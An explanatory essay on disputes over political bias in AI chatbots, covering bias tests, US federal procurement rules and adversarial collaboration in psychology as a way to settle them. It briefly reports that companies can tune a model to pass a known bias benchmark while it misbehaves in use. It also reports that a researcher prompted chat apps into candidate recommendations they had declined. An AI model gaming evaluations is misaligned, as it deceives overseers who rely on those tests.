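# Adversarial collaboration as a way to settle disputes about AI political bias

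## The dispute over AI political bias and why its tests convince so few people

An AI model is politically biased if its answers tend to favor one political side. Americans argue about whether the widely used models have such a bias, how large it is and who put it there. Advocacy groups, newspapers, academics and AI companies have run tests, but these have settled little because each camp tends to reject the other's results. Adversarial collaboration is a method from psychology for such disputes, in which the opponents design one study together and commit to its terms before anyone sees the results.

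### How a bias test works

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a huge quantity of text to write plausible replies to whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chat services that run on such models. The user types a prompt, and the company usually places a system prompt before it. This contains standing instructions that users do not normally see, which may cover tone, forbidden topics or how to handle contested questions. A political slant can enter through the training text, through later training in which people rate the model's answers, or through the system prompt, and readers cannot tell which from the answer. Programmers can also connect other software to a model through an interface called an API, where the same model may behave differently than it does in the chat app.

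A bias test puts political questions to a model and scores the answers. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the 2026 midterms, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges (language models that score another model's answers), one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3, favoring the Democratic side, to +3, favoring the Republican side. The judges were not told which setting had produced the answer. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, or roughly a tenth of a point on that scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

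Other testers use questionnaires written for people. The Political Compass Test, for instance, converts agreement or disagreement with 62 statements into a position on an economic and a social axis. Such tests measure lean, meaning how far a model's answers lie from a stated reference point, such as the answers of a party's voters. Testers can also measure even-handedness, meaning equal quality of treatment for requests that mirror each other politically. They usually do this with paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in their political side. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so two honest testers can reach opposite conclusions.

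### Who accuses and who doubts

The best-known accusation comes from the right. On December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused the creators of nearly every major AI model of holding secular and progressive views and building them into the models' answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group whose stated mission is to "document and combat the falsehoods and censorship" of the media and big technology companies, has run many tests to support this accusation. Around the November 2026 election, its researchers asked six models whether people should have to show photo ID to vote. Ruiz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is ONLY Top AI Model to Say ‘No’ to Photo ID*, reported that only ChatGPT answered "No", against the view of most Americans. The MRC already had a quarrel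 with newspapers and television, and its president, David Bozell, told Fox News that "the next phase of media bias" was unfolding.

The opposite accusation centers on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts that in July 2025 Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and the next day released a new version, which answered "sub-replacement fertility rates" instead. A coalition of civil society groups later warned the White House that Grok was "neither objective nor neutral", citing, among other things, its talk of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Four days after Vance's speech, Molloy (2026) complained in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that the vice president's accusation left out Musk,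 the only owner who had been caught doing what it described.

Some critics worry more about how companies will respond to pressure. The Brookings researchers accept that mainstream chatbots have historically skewed liberal, but think that tilting them rightward to please the administration would undermine trust just as badly. In tests run around autumn 2025, they found no sign that this had happened, except with Grok.

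One test from October 2026 produced evidence for both accusations. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok the Republican in 92%. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the API, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The chat apps had declined to answer the same question. Parikh replied that with some simple prompting he got the apps to make recommendations that largely matched the earlier ones, as Сизов reported in *Грок обирає республіканців, а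 OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026).

AI companies are the most consistent doubters of claims that their models are politically biased, and they have a commercial reason to be. Google told Fox News that it designed Gemini to give neutral responses that favor no ideology or candidate. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias.

There are academics on both sides of the dispute. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a paper on models and Swiss politics, lists many studies, covering dozens of models and many countries, in which models scored left of center on abstract questionnaires. Wulfsohn (2026) reported in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* that a Washington Post test from June 2026, which used different methods, also found a left lean. But the Swiss paper notes that none of the studies it reviews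 checked whether a lean on abstract statements predicts how a model handles a concrete policy decision, and its subtitle calls the bias "instrument-dependent".

A team led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared them with the positions of Swedish parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models showed no clear preference for any party, though Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. The researchers' full report, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), adds that the models tended to converge on the position of the Social Democrats, the largest party, and that every model leaned Democratic in a similar American setup. Much the same answers may count as centrist in Sweden and left-leaning in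 the United States. If so, part of the dispute is about which reference point to use, and more data won't settle that.

Here, an accuser is anyone who says that a model is biased, in any direction, and a skeptic is anyone who doubts that the bias exists, is as large as claimed, or means what is claimed. The same person can be an accuser in one dispute and a skeptic in another. Molloy, for example, is a skeptic about Vance's charge but an accuser of Grok. The MRC's vice president Dan Schneider accuses most of the industry but credits Grok with "a rare flash of transparency" for letting users see its sources.

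### What federal contracts have added to the dispute

Since July 2025 a finding of bias can, in principle, cost a company its business with the United States government. On July 23 of that year President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which appears in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It applies only to models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two conditions, the "Unbiased AI Principles":

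- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

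The word "intentionally" is a problem for testers because scoring a model's answers can reveal a lean but cannot show that anyone put it there on purpose. The order partly avoids this problem by letting vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing, for example, the system prompt. Critics also doubt the order's own neutrality because it uses DEI as its example, and the Brookings researchers describe the order as part of a push for conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality".

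The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies carry out such orders, followed with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It tells agencies to request a minimum set of documents from every vendor, including an acceptable use policy and a summary "card" on the model, system or data. An agency that wants more may ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. Agencies should also write the relevant requirements into contracts as material terms, so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order had already made the vendor liable for decommissioning costs in such a case. Neither the order nor the memo prescribes a test or sets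 a score at which a model stops being neutral.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then spent most of 2026 trying to turn the principles into contract language. Its March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. The June draft dropped that qualifier and required them to "ensure" it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Contractors protested, and one trade coalition wrote that companies reselling or operating other firms' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

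GSA largely gave way in the final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking is still to follow. The clause drops most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording and requires only "reasonable efforts" from contractors toward accuracy and objectivity. But Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the government keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases output bias, although there is no accepted way to measure such bias.

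Reactions to the clause were mixed. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Will quotes Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. McSherry did not object to testing models for bias, but she said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could label whatever they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the vendor.

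In a memo of October 20, the Pentagon told its acquisition leaders that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the three templates the memo supplied: one for choosing what a vendor must disclose, one for solicitations and one for the contract. Pentagon components may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

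All of this relies heavily on vendors' reports about themselves. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argued that the government should not leave testing to the parties who profit from a good result, since companies can tune a model to do well on a known benchmark even if it still misbehaves in use. Hickok also noted that an earlier OMB memo on buying AI required independent evaluation and that M-26-04 does not mention it. GSA reserves the right to run its own assessments, which partly addresses this complaint. But that would make the tester an administration whose vice president has already said what he thinks the answer is, so skeptics have little reason to consider it more neutral than OpenAI.

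### Three research methods and the distrust each addresses

Much of the distrust concerns who designed the test. OpenAI's evaluation looked for five kinds of bias, including a model stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side of an issue, and refusing political questions without cause. MRC Free Speech America, the MRC's technology project, rejected the result because the five categories left out what it regards as plain bias, such as whom ChatGPT blames for a government shutdown. But the MRC's own prompt on the shutdown asked for a one-word answer, Republicans or Democrats, before any explanation, and a skeptic can fairly reply that nobody can give a balanced answer in one word. The choice of test can also reverse the verdict. When the Brookings researchers gave Grok two political quizzes, it had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test but came out as an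 "establishment liberal" on the Pew Research Center's quiz.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who expect different results design and run a study together, on terms they agree on beforehand. Many of these collaborations have an arbiter, a third party both camps trust, who settles design disputes, keeps the work moving and may run the analysis. The aim is to remove the suspicion that an opponent rigged the test, since a camp that has approved the questions and the scoring cannot easily object to them afterward.

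Some people also suspect that testers publish only the results that suit them. Someone who reads that ChatGPT gave the wrong answer on voter ID may wonder how many other questions the researchers tried first, and someone who accuses a company of bias may wonder the same about the reassuring percentage it publishes. A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts in principle on its methods, before results exist. The researchers cannot quietly change the hypothesis to fit the data, and the journal cannot reject the paper because the result is dull or unwelcome. Registration alone does not prevent one-sided questions, because a single camp could register a slanted test and follow its plan exactly.

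Even when both camps accept the questions and the plan, they can disagree about how to calculate the results. Convovo's 97% and 92% are a good example because the studio published its records, so others could recount the answers. 林 (2026) did so in *AI也有政黨傾向？* and explained that both figures cover only the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican. Each model gave 1,437 answers in the main sample, including 313 refusals from GPT and 375 from Grok. With every answer counted, GPT picked the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 66% of the time. The tilt is still large, but an accuser will quote the first pair of numbers and a company the second, and either can defend the choice.

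In a many-analysts study, several teams independently analyze the same data to answer the same question. This helps show whether a finding depends on one team's choices, such as how to treat refusals. If the teams mostly agree, there is less reason to suspect that it does, and if their results vary widely, readers can see how much the reported result depended on the analysis.

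## How adversarial collaboration works and what it has achieved

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, gave adversarial collaboration its name. His interest in it began with a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he recalled that they had run many successful experiments on visual perception but disagreed about the role of attention in them. They decided to settle the question by experiment. Kahneman would design a study, and Treisman would agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the study produced that result, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his view and got the result she had predicted.

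Before a test, people reason forward from their theory and rarely spot the extra assumption that would reconcile it with an unwelcome result. Once they know the result, they can work backward to that assumption, which is much easier. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". It means people can sincerely agree that a test is fair and later, just as sincerely, reject its result. Accusers and skeptics may therefore dispute a finding of AI bias even if they approved the prompts.

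Kahneman still preferred joint research to the usual exchange, in which a scholar publishes a critique, the target replies and the critic answers the reply. He called such exchanges "angry science". In his experience, critics attack the weakest argument in a caricature of the other side's position, and hardly anyone concedes anything.

### The procedure

Kahneman and the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published a protocol for adversarial collaboration in 2001. Cory Clark, a behavioral scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for his work on forecasting, have since developed the method at the University of Pennsylvania. Their Adversarial Collaboration Project brings opponents together and guides them through a study.

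The participants first work out exactly what they disagree about. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) point out that some scientific conflicts are illusions, because the two sides use the same word for different things or measure the same thing in different ways. Such a dispute can run for years if nobody clarifies it.

Next they agree on a test. According to Clark, both parties must commit to "conditions of falsifiability" (Berger, 2022, *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*). They look for a feasible study that could come out either way, and each side says which result would make it modify its view at least slightly. In *Keep your enemies close* (2022), Clark, Tetlock and two colleagues explain why they think this takes an opponent. Open-science rules, such as sharing data, impose some discipline,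 but researchers can still pick the definition that protects their favorite theory, and an opponent has every reason to object when they do.

The participants then record their predictions before they see any data, today usually in a preregistration, which is a public, dated record of the hypotheses, methods and analysis. Kahneman and Hertwig found that they needed many notes because they later argued about what each had predicted, and their protocol made the arbiter responsible for keeping the record. It also required participants to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive, and it let each side propose one more experiment. This seems a sensible answer to the 15-point problem, since a clever objection raised afterward becomes the next test instead of simply canceling the last one.

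Kahneman didn't use an arbiter in adversarial collaborations with friends. He needed one to work with Hertwig, and they chose Mellers because both trusted her. Tetlock's ideal arbiter is a central authority who can put real pressure on the parties to be reasonable, but Clark told Berger that in practice she had been "mostly gentle".

Finally, the participants publish their findings together, whatever they are. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists this as the last step, after the participants identify their disagreement, agree on what evidence would resolve it and gather that evidence together. They can still disagree in the joint paper about what the results mean. Some teams also run the study as a registered report.

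Clark wants adversarial collaboration to make researchers' views converge. Kahneman thought that people "simply don't change their minds about anything that matters", and expected even successful collaborations to leave most participants where they started. He thought the benefit was in what everyone else learns, because when a theory needs one patch after another to survive its tests, this eventually becomes obvious to everyone "except perhaps the theorist". Kahneman's standard is more realistic for disputes about AI. A joint study might not change the minds of the Media Research Center or OpenAI, but it could still help a federal buyer decide whom to believe.

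### Early cases in psychology

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman thought in 2001 that their method was new. Edwin Locke, a psychologist who studies motivation, told them it was not, and the journal printed a correction, *Erratum* (2001). Locke had mediated a similar project with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, published in 1988.

Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people work harder toward goals they have helped to set. According to *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, Latham held that taking part made no substantial difference to commitment or performance, Erez held that it did, and both had experiments to support their view. Each systematically reviewed the other's studies, and together they designed four new ones. Much of the conflict turned out to come from the instructions. Erez's experimenters had assigned goals curtly,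 while Latham's had explained the reasons for them. Assigned goals that came with a reason worked about as well as goals people had helped to choose.

Both sets of earlier results were therefore sound, and the joint work revealed a procedural difference that neither side had thought important. Some conflicts between AI tests may have a similar cause. For example, Convovo and OpenAI disagreed about whether the API's answers are any guide to the chat app's, and they could find out by running the same prompts through both.

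The 2001 project dealt with the conjunction effect, the well-known mistake of judging a combination of two things more probable than one of them. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman named Linda, who was outspoken and had cared about social justice as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist. Many people chose the second, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

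*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes two claims by Hertwig. The first was that the conjunction effect disappears when the question is about frequencies, such as how many out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. The second was that people who still seemed to make the mistake had misread the question. They might take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, a larger group than the bank tellers alone. Hertwig proposed the wordings "and are" and "who are" to remove the ambiguity. Kahneman did not accept all of his predictions.

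They ran three experiments with Mellers as arbiter but did not resolve the dispute. Kahneman recalled that the work was "sometimes quite unpleasant", since both men wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other. He said all three of his experimental collaborations produced messy results and wrong predictions on both sides. This disappointed him at first, but he came to think it desirable. Researchers tend to choose experiments they expect to support their views, often without noticing, while an opponent pushes for ones that might prove them wrong.

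Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) closely repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, with 1,032 participants and two characters, Linda and a man named James. The conjunction effect appeared for Linda, and they found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording explains it. The effect did not appear for James, so FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a replication database, classes the outcome as mixed. Hertwig's explanation now looks weaker than it did in 2001, but it took a larger study by other researchers to show this.

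### The test of two theories of consciousness

The most expensive adversarial collaborations so far concern consciousness. According to Kahneman, the Templeton Foundation was spending $20 million on five large projects in which neutral laboratories collect the data and the theorists sign a promise to take unwelcome results seriously. He predicted that the theorists would break that promise.

One of these projects, Cogitate, compared two theories of consciousness and published its main results in *Nature* in 2025. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts form an integrated whole, and it arises mainly in the back of the brain's cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part. The researchers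 showed images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with three techniques. The first theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible. The second predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the content of the image and that there would be a burst of activity both when the image appeared and when it vanished.

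Each theory got some predictions right and an important one wrong. The researchers did not find the predicted lasting synchronization at the back of the cortex. They also found little of the predicted burst when the image vanished, and the prefrontal cortex carried only some of the content.

Neither camp gave up its theory, and the dispute became angrier. In September 2023, after the team announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the press had presented the theory as a leading one supported by the experiment, although the experiment tested only predictions that had little to do with the theory's core.

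This complaint points to a real weakness of the method. Every side has to be willing to make a prediction about the test, and the test they can most easily agree on may not matter much to any of them. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, the team behind INTREPID, another consciousness project, acknowledges that a theory with no direct implications for an experiment needs extra assumptions to yield a prediction, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction and lose little when it fails. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* adds that there are more than two dozen theories of consciousness, that each project takes years to compare a few of them, and that theorists can legitimately revise a theory after a bad result. On this view, it is unsurprising that Cogitate eliminated neither of the theories it tested.

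### Politically charged cases

Psychologists have argued since 1950 about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. Some say they do, some say both sides are about equally rigid, and others say the rigid people are at the two extremes. Of the disputes where researchers have tried adversarial collaboration, this one most resembles the dispute about AI, because much of it is about whether the standard tests are themselves slanted. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published work supporting each position. Another team member, who had no part in the design, ran all the analyses.

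The adversaries began by listing 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity. Each adversary separately rated every measure on how well it captured rigidity, how strongly they expected it to correlate with conservatism, and whether political content had leaked into it. They eliminated any measure that even one of them considered flawed. The only one that survived was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. In Times Higher Education's *'Adversarial collaboration' makes feuding scholars work together* (2023), Clark said that there had been 50 tests, and that the team had realized the usual scales were designed to make conservatives look more authoritarian. The published paper gives broader reasons for rejecting measures, including that some did not measure rigidity.

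The team then needed statements that were fair to both sides. They wrote 26 matched pairs, such as the claim that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. They tested these pairs and 46 possible sources of evidence on 2,012 Americans. They kept pairs in which one statement appealed to liberals and the other to conservatives, and sources that people on both sides trusted about equally. Each adversary could still reject any pair or source.

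In the main studies, 6,181 people rated the accuracy of the statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them and rated them again. In the first study, liberals moved toward the evidence by an average of 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. People at the extremes moved slightly less than moderates. Across the studies combined, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the researchers instead measured conservatism by people's feelings about particular issues, they found no reliable relationship with how far people moved.

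All the adversaries accepted these numbers, but they had not agreed beforehand on an effect size below which they would all treat the groups as equal. They thought any cutoff would be arbitrary and decided to weigh the results together at the end. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that people who believe conservatives are more rigid can therefore point to a small difference that appeared in both studies, while people who believe in symmetry can point to how close it is to zero. The team agreed that the difference has doubtful practical use. Co-author Danny Osborne told The College Fix, in *Professors study disputes long standing claim conservatives are more rigid thinkers*, that the effects were smaller than he had expected.

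Joint design changed what the researchers measured, which probably explains part of the drop in effect size, although they did not run the 43 rejected measures for comparison. The veto also narrowed the result to one kind of rigidity, and the team says other measures would almost certainly give different results. An adversary can also veto a good test because he expects to lose it. If accusers and skeptics applied the same veto to the existing tests of AI bias, they might well reject the Political Compass Test, but they might also be left with very few tests.

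Stern and Crawford (2021), in *Ideological Conflict and Prejudice*, studied why people dislike those who don't share their ideology, and whether the reasons are equally strong among liberals and conservatives. They surveyed 666 students and 347 online workers. On both sides, people who saw the other group as different from themselves reported more negative emotions and more prejudice. This link was stronger among liberals for political differences and, according to some less consistent evidence, stronger among conservatives for nonpolitical ones. A study of political differences alone would have made liberals look like the more prejudiced side. The data are correlational, so they cannot show that perceived difference causes prejudice.

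The next case concerned prompts that remind people to think about accuracy. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and their colleagues had found that people share less false news after such a prompt. In 2022 a group led by Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, wrote to the journal *Psychological Science* that the prompts had little to no effect on Republicans. The two groups then agreed to analyze the same experiments together. Martel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and ran 70 statistical models, which differed in how they defined a Republican or conservative, whom they excluded and which kind of prompt they covered.

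Accuracy prompts improved what Republicans shared in all 70 models. Fleischman (2024) reports in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* that the prompts reduced sharing of false headlines by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats. The effect was significantly weaker among Republicans in half of the models. The models all draw on the same experiments, so their results are not independent evidence.

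Joint work changed the analysis here. Neither camp could report only the statistical models that suited it, and the claim that prompts fail with Republicans did not hold up. But the teams disagreed about which analysis was critical. One team focused on a prompt that asks people to judge a single headline, for which the partisan gap was significant. The other looked at the whole range of models, where the gap appeared in some but not others. Pennycook told Fleischman that they "did not really come to an agreement" on whether the effect is truly smaller among Republicans. Two camps testing an AI model could end up in the same position if each considered a different prompt decisive.

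A German project, reported in *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* (Diehl, Revers and colleagues, 2025), examined why some students want universities to cancel talks. Two of the researchers, the proponents, had published a controversial earlier study and expected discrimination against conservative views to be the main reason. Two critics expected students to care about academic standards and about harm to vulnerable groups. A fifth researcher served as arbiter. The team recorded the rival predictions for each hypothesis before running the experiments.

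In the first experiment, 1,003 students read about fictional talks that varied in their politics, in whether they presented research or opinion, and in other respects. Support for canceling a talk was 31 percentage points higher when the view was conservative. Whether the talk was research or opinion made a difference of only 7 points. These results seemed to clearly favor the proponents, but the critics could reasonably reply that students might reject a conservative claim because they thought it harmful. So the team ran a second experiment that spelled out the possible harms of both conservative and progressive statements. The gap was still 20 points, and mentioning harm added only 4.

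In the third experiment, the researchers asked students how harmful they found each statement. They estimated that perceived harm accounted for between 49% and 66% of the effect of a conservative view, and viewpoint discrimination for the rest. The two shares did not differ significantly, and the team concluded that the evidence supported both camps. If they had stopped after the second experiment, they would have reported that viewpoint discrimination outweighed everything else by an order of magnitude. The final estimate is less secure than the earlier ones because the researchers could randomly assign the statements but not how harmful students found them.

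The proponents had also declared in advance that support for restrictions above 20% would be a problem. In the first experiment, 23% of students wanted to cancel a conservative research talk, and 19% wanted to withdraw the speaker's teaching post. Both figures were close to the threshold, one above it and one below. The critics had never agreed to that threshold, so it gave them no reason to change their minds.

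In March 2026 another team reported on one of psychology's longest-running political arguments, whether tests of unconscious racial attitudes predict discrimination. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* describes their study of 2,114 white Americans in established laboratory tasks. Participants' stated attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behavior, and the indirect tests explained about another 2.5%. The collaborators say their results can be read optimistically or pessimistically, much as Bowes and colleagues said of theirs.

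Sometimes the two sides turn out to be right about different things. In an online exchange with Clark and Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*, the psychologist Lee Jussim recalled that he had already found many social stereotypes surprisingly accurate when R. R. McCrae's team reported that national stereotypes were not accurate at all. McCrae invited him to collaborate, and they wrote two papers that found high accuracy in stereotypes about sex and age, and a third that confirmed McCrae's result on nationality.

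### What the participants say about it

Isch and colleagues asked participants in adversarial collaborations how they looked back on the process. In spring 2022 they searched for published collaborations and added a few others they knew of, including some that were nearly finished. The topics ranged from loss aversion to parapsychology. They wrote to all 87 participants in 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied; 24 filled in a survey and five gave interviews. Three had been arbiters, and most of the others had been adversaries.

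Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project of similar scope, mainly because of long discussions about method at the start. They most often reported no personal conflict. A majority thought the result was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, though nine of them had reservations, such as wanting to choose their opponent very carefully. One said no, and one had retired.

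The answers about changing one's mind were less encouraging. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. The question covered shifts by either party, so some of the 34% may have meant mostly their opponents. Nobody said that the results favored the opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. People whose side did badly may have been less likely to reply. If not, some respondents were probably explaining away unfavorable results, as Kahneman described.

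The arbiters' accounts help explain why so few people changed their minds. One who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results had not called for it because they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating. Arbiters also described pausing heated meetings, negotiating with the camps in separate email threads and chasing busy people about deadlines. One kept herself from knowing which experimental condition was which until she had analyzed the data and written up the results. The respondents recommended that anyone planning a collaboration use such an arbiter, choose opponents carefully, include both senior and junior researchers, and make a written agreement before starting.

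The responses came only from people who had finished a collaboration or nearly finished one. The researchers knew of one project that had broken down, with the two sides publishing separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration responded. They also could not contact people whose attempts never became public. The survey therefore cannot be used to determine how often adversarial collaborations fail or why. It is also only weak evidence that conflict is rare, because the projects with the worst conflicts are the most likely to have collapsed. Participants judged the quality of their own papers, and no one compared those papers with similar studies by like-minded teams. Clark and Tetlock also have a stake in the results, because they lead the project that promotes the method and coauthored the rigidity study, whose participants were among those they contacted.

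Chris Ferguson, a psychologist who has done a couple of adversarial collaborations, told Clark and Jussim that they work best between people who like each other and are curious whether they are wrong. In many fields, he said, opponents have spent years trying to destroy each other, and it is "fantasy" to expect them to spend several more working together. Funding is another obstacle. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture based on one of the longer projects, warns that one or two joint experiments will not resolve a decade-long debate, and that a larger program needs commitment from both sides and substantial money.

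Tetlock has doubts about using the method in disputes with high policy stakes, where the participants are "enmeshed with particular political constituencies". He told Berger that the parties may fear different mistakes. Someone accusing an AI company of bias may think it worse to miss a real bias than to allege a false one, and the company will usually think the reverse. They would then set different standards of proof for the same data, and Tetlock did not see how an experiment could settle that. The adversaries in the cases above were academics, who risked some embarrassment if they lost, but an AI company could also be risking its federal contracts.

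## Turning an accusation into claims that can be tested

The accusation "This model is left-wing" can mean at least six different things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

| Claim | Reference point it needs | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers lie closer to one party's voters (lean) | Both parties' voters' answers to the same questions | The model's answers are about equally far from both |
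| The model treats mirrored requests unequally (even-handedness) | Its answer to the other request in each pair, and the usual variation between answers | Answers differ no more across the political divide than they do when nothing political changes |
| Readers see a slant (perceived slant) | Ratings from readers in both parties | Readers in both parties rate the answers as balanced |
| Its factual errors favor one side | Facts that both camps accept, including some awkward for each party | Its errors favor each side about equally often |
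| Its makers intended the lean | Their instructions, training records and public statements | Records show that the lean came from something they did not choose for political reasons |
| It moves users' opinions | Similar people who did not use it | Users' opinions end up where the other group's do |

A model can fit one of these descriptions and not another. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a model gave balanced text in response to all 84 political prompts it was given. Yet a classifier that read the model's internal activity placed nearly all the cases slightly on the Republican side, while earlier studies had found that models lean left on questionnaires. The paper suggests that questionnaires may create the left lean by forcing a choice the model would not otherwise make. That is a good reason not to infer a model's ordinary behavior from a questionnaire, but the forced choice is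 what matters for users who do ask for a one-word answer.

### Lean depends on who the model is compared with

The Swedish study led from Chalmers, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, shows how much a measurement of bias depends on the reference point. The researchers took 97 of their 107 issues from popular online questionnaires that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. The questionnaires also supplied each party's position, from −2 for complete disagreement to +2 for complete agreement. The researchers combined every issue with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief or a social media caption. They ran each combination in three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as an LLM judge, classified the texts, and the researchers converted its labels to the parties' scale. They then averaged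 the gap between each model's positions and each party's, using only the neutral versions.

The Social Democrats were the closest party by a small margin. Claude's average distance was 1.48 points from the Social Democrats, 1.60 from the center-right Moderates, and 1.72 from both the Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats. Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between any model's distances to any two parties.

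The method probably makes the models look more centrist than they are. A party's position can never be 0 on this scale, so a model that wrote only neutral text would be at least one point from every party on every issue. It would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's politics. GPT wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 issues, so its distances are weak evidence of which party it resembles. Human review of the LLM judge's work was also unfinished.

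Individual issues are more informative. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the other five models averaged +0.83. That put the five models far from the Social Democrats, the largest party of the Swedish left, which scored −2, as did the Moderates and the Sweden Democrats. An American would probably still call the five models left-wing on this question.

The result was much clearer when American voters were the reference point. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of writing tasks in English and compared older models with Democratic and Republican users of a political website. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of 20 issues. The choice of country probably explains part of the contrast with Sweden, but the two studies also used different models and issues, and the Swedish comparison used parties' official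 positions rather than voters' views. A joint study could isolate the effect of country by scoring the same answers against both countries' parties.

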